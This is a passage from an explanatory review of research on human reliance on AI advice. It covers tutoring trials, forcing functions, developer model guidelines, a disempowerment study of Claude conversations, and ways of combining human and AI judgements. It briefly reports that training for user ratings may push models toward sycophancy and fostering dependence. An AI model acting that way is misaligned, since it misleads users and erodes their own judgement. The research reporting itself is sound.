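de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, argues that such delays are hard to maintain in workplaces that reward speed. If a rival tool gives the same advice without the wait, an organisation will be under pressure to switch. Experts may also find it tedious, or even insulting, to record a judgement before every piece of advice that they could have assessed directly. Novices have more to gain, partly because they need the practice.

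Prompts may also lose their effect. People learn to dismiss security warnings they see repeatedly, and de Jong expects the same of questions meant to make them reflect. A loan officer who has to justify every decision may soon paste in the same sentence each time. Most experiments last a single session, so they cannot detect this.

These studies also provide little evidence about people who would stop using the tool, because paid participants have a reason to finish the task. Even so, Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. A company can't exclude its careless users, who are presumably among those who most need a forcing step and are quickest to click through it.

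### When the first answer sticks

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer protects them from being anchored by it, meaning pulled towards it because they saw it first. But it may anchor them to their own initial answer instead. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, someone who answers first and then switches at the rates found in experiments gets about five fewer right than someone who accepts every AI verdict. If the AI is right 95 times, they get about 16 fewer right.

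This comparison makes requiring an answer first look worse than it probably is, because few people accept all the advice they get. In the meal experiment, answering first did not perform detectably worse than waiting or asking for advice. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they formed their own judgement before seeing the recommendation. Still, the risk of answering first grows as models improve, and someone who has typed out three reasons for a wrong answer has more to retract than someone who has only waited.

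Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. The AI's confidence, if calibrated, could help identify those cases. At the rates in the meal experiment, forcing would increase right answers by about five per hundred where the AI is 60% confident, and reduce them by about three per hundred where it is 90% confident. An interface could therefore show the AI's answer immediately when its confidence is high, and ask for the person's own judgement first when it is low. But users would soon learn that being asked signals low confidence, and might assume that the other answers need no checking.

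## Assistants and work routines that preserve skill

Making people reason before accepting advice is mostly meant to improve the decision they are working on. They may still be no better at the next decision, or do worse once the AI is gone.

### Two versions of a maths tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) compared two AI assistants in an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students practised problems and then took an exam without notes or devices. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had an AI tutor. Both assistants were built on GPT-4.

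| Average score | Books and notes | Chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, alone | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Compared with books and notes, the chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores, and its true effect was probably between a loss of three percentage points and a gain of two. The tutor therefore avoided most of the harm, but its large gain in practice scores did not carry over to the exam.

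The two versions differed only in their prompts, the hidden instructions given to the model. The chatbot was told to help with the problem and follow the student's instructions. The tutor had to ask for the student's work before helping, give as little information as possible at first, and never give the full solution. If a student simply typed the right answer, the tutor had to ask for an explanation.

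Teachers also gave the tutor the solution to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers expected some students to read the slope as 2, the number in front of x. If they did, the tutor would tell them that the equation wasn't in the form y = mx + c, where m is the slope. Rearranging it gives a slope of 2/3.

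The tutor therefore gave more accurate help as well as withholding answers. Without the teachers' solutions, GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found little sign that the chatbot harmed students by teaching them wrong methods. Its errors in reasoning lowered scores on the practice problems where they occurred, but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Students most often asked the chatbot, "What is the answer?", and its arithmetic slips hurt their practice scores about as much as its errors in reasoning, so they had probably copied its answers without working through them. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on such problems, but students could copy from it just as easily.

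The students didn't notice the effect on their learning. Those who used the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. A school or employer that asks people whether an assistant is helping them learn may therefore get the wrong answer.

### Why tutoring trials disagree

AI doesn't usually harm learning in experiments. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* combined 14 studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But results varied widely across trials in 2026, even when the tutors all avoided giving answers.

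Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Scores in these classrooms rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others (interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%.

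*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial maths sessions. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the same practice without the tutor.

The Tennessee students had the tutor one click away but seldom used it. The median student sent it a message on a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. To get help from the tutor, a student has to notice a mistake, work out what to ask and be willing to ask, which is hardest for those who understand least.

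In Sierra Leone, teachers made Gemini part of the lesson. They introduced the topic, had students work with the AI in pairs, led a class discussion and summed up the main points. Students used it for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 Google had requested. No group had the same lessons without AI, so the pair work and discussion may have caused part of the gain. The alternatives to AI also differed between the two places. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, while the Tennessee comparison group had small-group teaching and other maths software.

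In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at maths gained more than weaker students. If the trend was a straight line, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. A tutor that asks questions may help most when a student already knows enough to answer them.

Encouragement from a person doesn't guarantee that students will use an AI tutor enough to learn from it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the students who worked on their own never used it, despite having time set aside, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from in-person tutors added one to four minutes but didn't improve reading scores.

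As in Sierra Leone, teachers played a large part in a successful university trial. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.59). The researchers mostly used supervised pen-and-paper exams, in which students couldn't raise their scores by having AI do the work.

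Students sometimes do better with AI help from the start than when they must first work alone. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam that paid them according to their results. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, while others had to read the textbook alone first. Those with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, according to the summary *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. Students who read a difficult passage without being able to ask about it may waste effort they could have spent understanding it.

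A tutor can also increase practice by matching the difficulty of problems to each student. Angel Chung's system did this in an online programming course, and AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that it raised scores on a handwritten exam by 0.15 standard deviations. Students spent more time on problems and made more attempts, though they didn't complete more problems. The gain is widely equated with six to nine months of schooling, but The Hechinger Report quotes Chung as acknowledging that this is "not a perfect estimate".

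### Explaining the likely mistake

Outside a classroom, people usually want a recommendation, and few would accept an assistant that answered every question with another question. The assistant could still teach them something by explaining its recommendation well.

Most explanations list the reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation compares that choice with another, ideally the one the person would have made. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025) with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggested Pilates. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training builds muscle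 better, but Pilates does much more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would also have covered the intensity of Pilates and Natalie's preference for indoor groups, which have little to do with the likely mistake.

The researchers predicted what people would choose using a simple model trained on earlier participants' unaided answers. Participants in the main experiment made five decisions alone, 14 with their assigned form of help, and five more alone. The AI was right in ten of the 14. The final scores below are adjusted for how well people did at the start.

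| Help in the middle 14 decisions | Right with help | Right alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 57% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice did better alone than those who saw ordinary explanations, and made about equally good decisions while they had help. The gain was eight percentage points, or 0.4 more right answers per person, on only five final questions. The result is promising, but the researchers tested people immediately and didn't check what they remembered later.

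The comparison may matter more than the prediction. When the AI contrasted its choice with a randomly selected exercise, people got 41% right afterwards, and the difference from 47% could be due to chance. Asking people for their own answer first also had no detectable advantage over having the AI predict it, and it made them feel less competent.

Better explanations didn't help people reject wrong advice. People followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions with either ordinary explanations or the predicted contrast, and 59% when they had answered first. When the AI was wrong, it compared its choice with one that was usually even worse, which made its mistake look reasonable. Someone who had first answered correctly would instead read an argument against their own answer. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using contrastive explanations when the AI is confident. That would work only if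 the AI were usually right when it was confident.

### What developers tell their models

A general-purpose assistant has to serve both people who want to learn and people who only want a task done. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the January 2026 version, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. The constitution also tells Claude not to encourage dependence that isn't in the person's interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while helping them find other sources of support.

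OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, includes an example in which a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints instead of answers. If a student tells the model to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. Under a section added in October 2025, models should also support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

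Both companies thus rely largely on users and developers to ask for teaching. This respects people's choices, but a junior employee who asks for a finished report may not realise that writing it would have taught them something. The constitution's test of what a person would endorse on reflection is sensible but hard for a model to apply to a one-line request.

Users who want to practise can turn on a learning mode, such as ChatGPT's study mode, Claude's learning mode or Gemini's Guided Learning, which asks questions and guides them through a task in steps. Anthropic's programming tool also has a mode that leaves some of the code for the user to write. Users can turn these modes off whenever they want a quick answer. The students in Turkey couldn't do that, because they had no access to other websites and adults watched the room. The Turkish results are therefore weak evidence of what happens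 when a student with homework due in ten minutes has both a tutor and an ordinary chatbot.

### Dependence in real conversations

Only observation can show whether a company's models behave as its guidance intends. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". The term covers three risks: that a conversation gives someone false beliefs, that the person hands moral judgements to the AI, and that they let it make decisions that should reflect their own values.

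To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A smaller Claude model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation counted as severe if the AI confirmed a delusion or if the user left many decisions to the AI across different parts of life.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The models also screened for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had written. Signs that people had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates of harm may be higher, since people who regret following advice don't necessarily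 return to tell the chatbot.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked the AI what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages with little or no change.

These rates are uncertain because the events are so rare. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and one level separates "moderate" from "severe". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Because the researchers looked at separate conversations, they couldn't tell how many users were affected or whether someone became more dependent over months.

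They measured dependence on the AI as a separate risk factor. Mild dependence could mean habitually checking with the AI, while severe dependence meant being unable to get through the day without it. Conversations with more signs of dependence tended to have more disempowerment potential. This doesn't show that either causes the other, since someone in a crisis may both rely heavily on a chatbot and hold false beliefs.

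The study doesn't measure deskilling. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Researchers also can't tell from a transcript what the user could have done alone. The results don't test the January 2026 constitution, because the conversations took place before Anthropic published it.

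In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Training models to earn good ratings may therefore encourage dependence as well as sycophancy. In another test, a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering one.

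### Practising without AI at work

Somebody has to protect time for practice at work, because an employee with a deadline has little reason to choose the slower method. According to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended in 2013 that pilots use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Employers could similarly schedule some work without AI.

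Occasional unaided work may not be enough to preserve skill. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study already had days without AI, and their detection fell on those days. If it fell because they had learned to wait for the AI to mark growths, days without AI would help only if they also went back to searching actively.

Unaided work can also be worse for patients. In the randomised trials, AI raised the share of examinations that found a growth by eight percentage points. At that rate, doing 100 of every 1,000 examinations without AI would mean finding growths in about eight fewer patients. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on old recordings whose outcomes it knows. The doctors would search each recording themselves, commit to an answer and then see what they had missed. Recordings can't exercise every skill, however, because the doctor can't move the camera.

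Employers also need to know whether unaided performance is falling, which takes a lot of data. Suppose a doctor who used to find growths in 28.4% of examinations now finds them in 22.4%, the drop reported in Poland. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the drop and 820 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Few doctors would do that many within a useful time. Hospitals could pool the results of several doctors, but might then miss one doctor's decline. A set of recordings that every doctor assesses once a year would give a clearer comparison, because the difficulty of the cases wouldn't change.

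Another option is to train people on the AI's failures. Researchers have experimented with training sessions that help people understand how an AI behaves, according to Buçinca and colleagues. A radiology department could train doctors on a mix of cases its system had missed and cases it had judged correctly, so that they don't learn to reject its advice by default. The training would need updating with every new model, and it would work better for a system that fails in consistent ways than for a chatbot that gets one question wrong and three similar ones right.

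Graded tutorials are one way to make unaided practice routine without banning AI. In *What's Old Is New* (2026), some students in a ten-week probability course took graded small-group tutorials. They still handed in written homework, but only their tutorial performance counted towards the homework part of their grade. Students could get help from AI at home but had to show their own understanding in the tutorial. The study reports that the tutorials improved learning, although part of the benefit may come from extra time, since students in the ordinary version could skip their weekly sessions. A law firm could similarly have trainees explain an AI-assisted letter's reasoning to a colleague without looking at the screen.

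The choice of tool may also affect whether people keep their skills. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that older software made people work with the intermediate steps. A spreadsheet shows its formulas, and a search engine returns sources that the user has to compare. A chatbot often replaces these steps with one finished answer. The paper presents no new measurements, but its argument suggests that an analyst could ask an AI for a spreadsheet with working formulas instead of a paragraph with the result. The analyst would still have to read the formulas to learn anything from them.

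Researchers have tested guided tutors in randomised trials, so the evidence for them is much stronger than for any of these workplace routines. The case for scheduled unaided work rests mainly on precedent and on studies that suggest skills decline without practice. An employer could test scheduled unaided work fairly cheaply by introducing it in some teams before others and giving all of them the same unaided assessment.

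### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

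Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still have no time to read the whole image, or have lost the skill to read it well alone. Another article of the Act, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article explicitly requires organisations to check whether those people can still do the work without AI.

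## Combining judgements so that errors stay independent

People who record an answer before seeing the AI's advice still have to decide whether to change it, and most do this badly. An organisation can remove that decision by having the person and the AI judge each case separately and settling disagreements by a fixed rule.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's advice, and the second person's answer is final. A screening programme that now has two radiologists read every mammogram could have the second read only those on which the first and the AI disagree.

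Let h be the accuracy of the people and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all of them err independently. The final answer to a yes-or-no question can be right in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: h·a
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: h·(1 − a)·h
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: (1 − h)·a·h

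The tree's accuracy is the sum of these. With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, it is 56% + 9.8% + 16.8% = 82.6%. The first person and the AI disagree in 14% + 24% = 38% of cases, which need a second person.

These are the accuracies from the earlier example of a hundred cases, in which a person who received advice got about 75 right.

| | Cases | Right with advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
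| Only the AI right | 24 | 8.2 | 16.8 |
| Only the first person right | 14 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75.4 | 82.6 |

The tree's gain over advice comes entirely from the 24 cases that only the AI got right, and the tree does slightly worse than advice in the 14 cases that only the first person got right. People seldom drop a wrong answer they have already given, and the second person has no earlier answer to defend.

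Some of this gain comes from extra work, since the tree uses 1.38 people per case and advice uses one. But the extra work is small for the accuracy it adds. If three people voted instead, with the third voting only when the first two disagreed, they would be right 78.4% of the time and the organisation would need 2.42 people per case.

The tree overrules the AI only when both people reject its answer. It therefore beats the AI alone only if two people are more often right together against a wrong AI than wrong together against a right one:

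h²(1 − a) > (1 − h)²a

For people who are right 70% of the time, this holds until the AI's accuracy reaches about 84%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the tree would score about 89%, which is ten points better than the same people would do with advice but six points worse than the AI.

### What it would have done with real decisions

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the bowel, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Nobody in these studies had used the tree, so the researchers simulated it by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI and working out the answer the tree would have produced. They compared these answers with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

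The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for hotel reviews, with the other tasks in between.

When the AI correctly contradicted the first person, the second person in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people given the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people given the advice. The AI contradicted the first person correctly in about 21 of every 100 cases and wrongly in 13. Compared with giving people advice, the tree therefore gained about eight right answers per 100 cases and lost about four.

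The 47% also shows that the errors were not independent. If they had been, the second person would have rejected the AI's wrong answers as often as they judged other cases correctly. Many of the cases the AI got wrong were presumably hard for people too. With the observed rates of 71% and 47%, the tree's score in the hundred cases falls from 82.6 to about 80. The tree still beats advice by four points, close to the gain that Berger and colleagues measured, but it does no better than the AI alone.

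A simulation also leaves out how people would behave if they knew the rule. A second reader who sees only disputed cases might look harder, or might guess what the AI had said. The first reader might become careless because someone else will catch some mistakes. But everyone in the tree judges without help, which should give them more practice than getting advice does.

The results depend heavily on who the second person is. In the five datasets where the researchers could sort people by their unaided accuracy, a second person from the best third helped everyone: people in the worst third did 17 points better in the tree than with advice, and people in the best third did 5.6 points better. When the second person came from the worst third, the tree did one to three points worse than advice. A hospital could therefore have trainees read first and keep its senior doctors for the disputed cases.

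In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared the tree with a vote among three people. Across six datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The researchers also point out that an organisation can choose which mistakes it prefers by adjusting how readily the AI flags a case. If the AI flags everything, one person's suspicion is enough to flag a tumour, but if it flags nothing, both people have to suspect one. A cancer screening programme would want to be nearer the first setting, and an investor wary of bad deals nearer the second.

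### Where the tree breaks down

The tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points more often when the AI was right. At these rates, advice would be better overall only if the AI were wrong in nearly half of cases. But an AI with good average accuracy can still be wrong about most cases of one kind, such as a rare tumour. For those patients, the tree would do more harm than advice.

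The tree also depends on people who can do the task. People judging the hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, so using them to settle disagreements was little better than chance. With an AI that was right 87% of the time, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with advice that came with explanations or similar help, in 16 versions. The tree did better in eleven, about the same in two and worse in three. Those three were all versions of the hotel-review task, where people would have done best to accept more of the advice. The tree is also of little use to the tenant with the deposit, who has no training in housing law and probably no second person to ask.

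Shared errors are a less visible problem. In their paper on the tree and voting, Berger and colleagues model them by assuming that the AI and the second person each copy the first person's answer some of the time and otherwise judge independently. The model doesn't require actual copying, since people and machines that learned from similar cases will agree in much the same way. Suppose that each copies 30% of the time, while the AI stays 80% accurate overall and the second person 70%. The first person and the AI then disagree in only 25 of 100 cases instead of 38, so the tree needs the second person less often and seems to work more smoothly. But the first person and the AI are both wrong in 12 cases instead of six, and the tree's accuracy falls to 77%, below the AI's 80%.

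This matches the results in the six datasets, where the tree always did better than the human vote but worse than the AI alone. In five of the six, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's. A person and an AI were therefore a better combination than two people, but the two people were too alike to correct the AI reliably. The main reason to use the tree instead of the AI alone is therefore accountability, because at least one person has independently reached every final answer.

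### Majorities of AI advisers

Asking another chatbot costs almost nothing, whereas a second radiologist is expensive. The mathematical case for combining judgements comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right more than half the time and the judges err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges, 84% with five and 95% with fifteen.

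AI models share too many errors for combining their judgements to work well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the majority did worse than the best model. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or using other established methods of combining them, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

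Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are no longer current. The more useful result for someone consulting several chatbots is that when all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

Users can also easily misread disagreement among advisers. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often competent, independent advisers would split, with at least two on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet the advisers split 61% of the time. A user who took every split as a sign of trouble would reject a lot of good advice.

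As a panel of advisers grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, but at different rates. If each of K advisers is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ᴷ, and the chance that the panel is nearly unanimous shrinks roughly like pᴷ. The two rates are equal when p = 4(1 − p), or p = 4/5. If the advisers' accuracy is 80% or above, a split never becomes more likely than a correct majority. Below 80%, it eventually does, first with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with six at 60%.

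A designer can't use the 4/5 boundary to decide how many advisers to show, because a split panel can still be right. The size of the majority is more informative. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. An interface could show the accuracy for that split next to the vote, but it would have to use the panel's actual record, because shared errors make agreement weaker evidence than it would be from independent advisers.

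### Pressure from a panel

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use such panels. Each of the 348 participants judged 50 cases of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. Participants answered each case, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then revise their answer. The AIs were small statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

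Three advisers were more accurate than one in two of the tasks, at about 74% compared with 71% for income and 68% compared with 64% for dating. The number of advisers made no detectable difference to predictions of reoffending, and five advisers were not detectably more accurate than one in any task.

The degree of agreement among the advisers had a larger effect. The table covers panels of three advisers, in cases where the majority contradicted the participant's first answer.

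| Task | Adopted right advice: unanimous | Adopted right advice: 2 to 1 | Kept own right answer: unanimous | Kept own right answer: 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity made people much more likely to accept advice, but it didn't clearly help them tell right advice from wrong. In the income task, they adopted unanimous advice 90% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. In the other two tasks, they adopted it slightly more often when it was wrong, though these averages are unreliable because unanimous mistakes were rare. Following a unanimous panel still helped on average because the panel was usually right.

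In panels of five AIs, a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. In the reoffending task, people who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 38% of the time when one AI dissented. Switching also fell in the dating task, but in the income task the drop could be due to chance. When the panel split 3 to 2, its advice didn't detectably improve accuracy in any task. Some participants said that disagreement between the AIs confused them.

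Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how often people followed them. Some participants described feeling pushed by a majority, while others said they were just counting votes, which is sensible if the advisers are independent. Participants had to identify which facts each AI had emphasised before continuing, so they probably read the advice more carefully than most users would.

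Designers can easily produce agreement that misleads users. For example, a company could show users three assistants that all run on the same model. When the assistants agreed, users would feel pressure to go along with them, but would have little more evidence than one assistant provides.

### One model in several roles

Developers often try to get variety from one model by giving it different personas, meaning characters or roles to play. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had GPT-5.5 Chat play a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert. All three read the same evidence, judged whether it supported a claim, read each other's arguments and judged again. Their errors remained strongly correlated, and their second-round arguments added little to those from the first round.

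Rewriting the sceptic's instructions raised accuracy by about five points in one comparison and again in a repeat. But the panel got 49 of the 120 test questions wrong under every set of instructions that Ji tried. The personas mainly changed how readily the panel accepted a claim, which can help when the model accepts too many claims or too few, but not when all three roles lack a needed fact.

Personas may do more for creative work, where variety is the goal. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with one change, having a model write 300 plot ideas as ten different characters, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean. On a scale where identical texts score 100, ideas from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for ideas from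 the original experiment's single plain prompt.

Participants then wrote 97 short stories, some after seeing these ideas. The stories written with AI ideas were no more alike than those written without them, whereas Doshi and Hauser had found a clear increase in similarity. The experiment was small, with only a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, so it doesn't prove that personas prevent homogenisation. In one analysis, stories by people who could see a single AI idea varied more than stories by people who saw none, but a more cautious analysis did not confirm this.

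The measure of similarity between the texts reflects what happens in a story as well as its wording. But a story can't be wrong, so the result isn't evidence about errors. Ten personas could each explain a tenancy rule differently and all get the deadline wrong.

### Training predictors to fail on different people

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how a developer with one set of data can train several accurate predictors that rarely all misjudge the same person. For instance, if one predictor wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant, a company that screens applicants for several banks would want that person to have a real chance with the next predictor.

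The obvious method is to train each predictor on separate data. If each of three predictors trained this way has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular applicant, the chance that all three misjudge that applicant is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But three full-sized datasets are expensive, and splitting one dataset into three leaves each predictor with less to learn from.

Their alternative uses the random choices that many training methods make, which are controlled by a starting number called a seed. A method is replicable if the same seed almost always produces the same predictor, even from a different sample of data. Because the sample then hardly affects the result, whether a predictor misjudges a given applicant depends mostly on the seed, and the developer can draw as many independent seeds as needed. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of every predictor misjudging that applicant shrinks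 exponentially with the number of predictors, within limits set by how replicable the method is and how often one predictor misjudges the applicant. Since replicability is a demanding requirement, they see this as an added benefit for developers who want replicability anyway.

Of these attempts to create variety, only this one aims at independent errors, and it succeeds only where the errors come from chance in the training, not from gaps in the data. Suppose that one creditworthy applicant in a hundred has an unusual work history. A random sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of including no such applicant, in which case all the predictors, whatever their seeds, may reject people like that. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 460 records. Chatbots from different companies presumably have the same problem when the text they all learned from lacks the answer to a question or contains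 a wrong one.

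## Making a group's reasoning visible

Committees, juries and hiring panels usually talk before they decide, although a fixed rule could combine their judgements without discussion. Discussion lets one member supply a fact that the others lack. It can also hide a shared error, because three people repeating one chatbot's argument sound as if they each reached the same conclusion independently.

A group using AI advice needs to know what each member thought before seeing it, since only those judgements are independent of the AI. The group also needs to know which reasons members found themselves and which they took from the AI, because a reason from the AI is one piece of evidence, however many people repeat it. Finally, it needs to see where members still disagree, because a lone objector may know something the others have missed.

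### A committee with and without a record

Suppose five members of a council committee are deciding whether to renew a youth club's grant. Each has read the club's application and asked a chatbot about it. At the meeting, four want to end the grant, and several mention that attendance fell by a third. The committee ends the grant, and the minutes record that members were concerned about attendance.

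A record of each member's reasoning would have told the committee more.

| Member | Before AI advice | After AI advice | Main reason | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Renew | End | Attendance fell by a third | AI |
| B | Renew | End | Attendance fell by a third | AI |
| C | End | End | Attendance fell by a third | AI |
| D | End | End | Another club is opening nearby | Own knowledge |
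| E | Renew | Renew | Repairs closed the building | Own visit |

Before the AI's advice, three of the five voters favoured renewing the grant. Three of the four votes against it now rest on a single claim from the AI, that visits to the club fell from 5,200 to 3,500 a year. The claim is accurate, but repairs had closed the building for 17 weeks. In the 35 weeks it was open, the club averaged 100 visits a week, the same as the year before.

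The committee might still end the grant because of the new club nearby, but no longer because of a misread figure. If E had missed the meeting, the record would not have revealed the repairs, but it would still have shown that three votes depended on one unchecked claim.

The complete record is a proposal. Experiments have tested related ideas, mostly by having an AI take part in the discussion.

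### An AI that argues back

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. A person in this role may argue half-heartedly or worry about annoying colleagues. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5. They had earlier found that groups accept wrong AI advice more often than individuals do.

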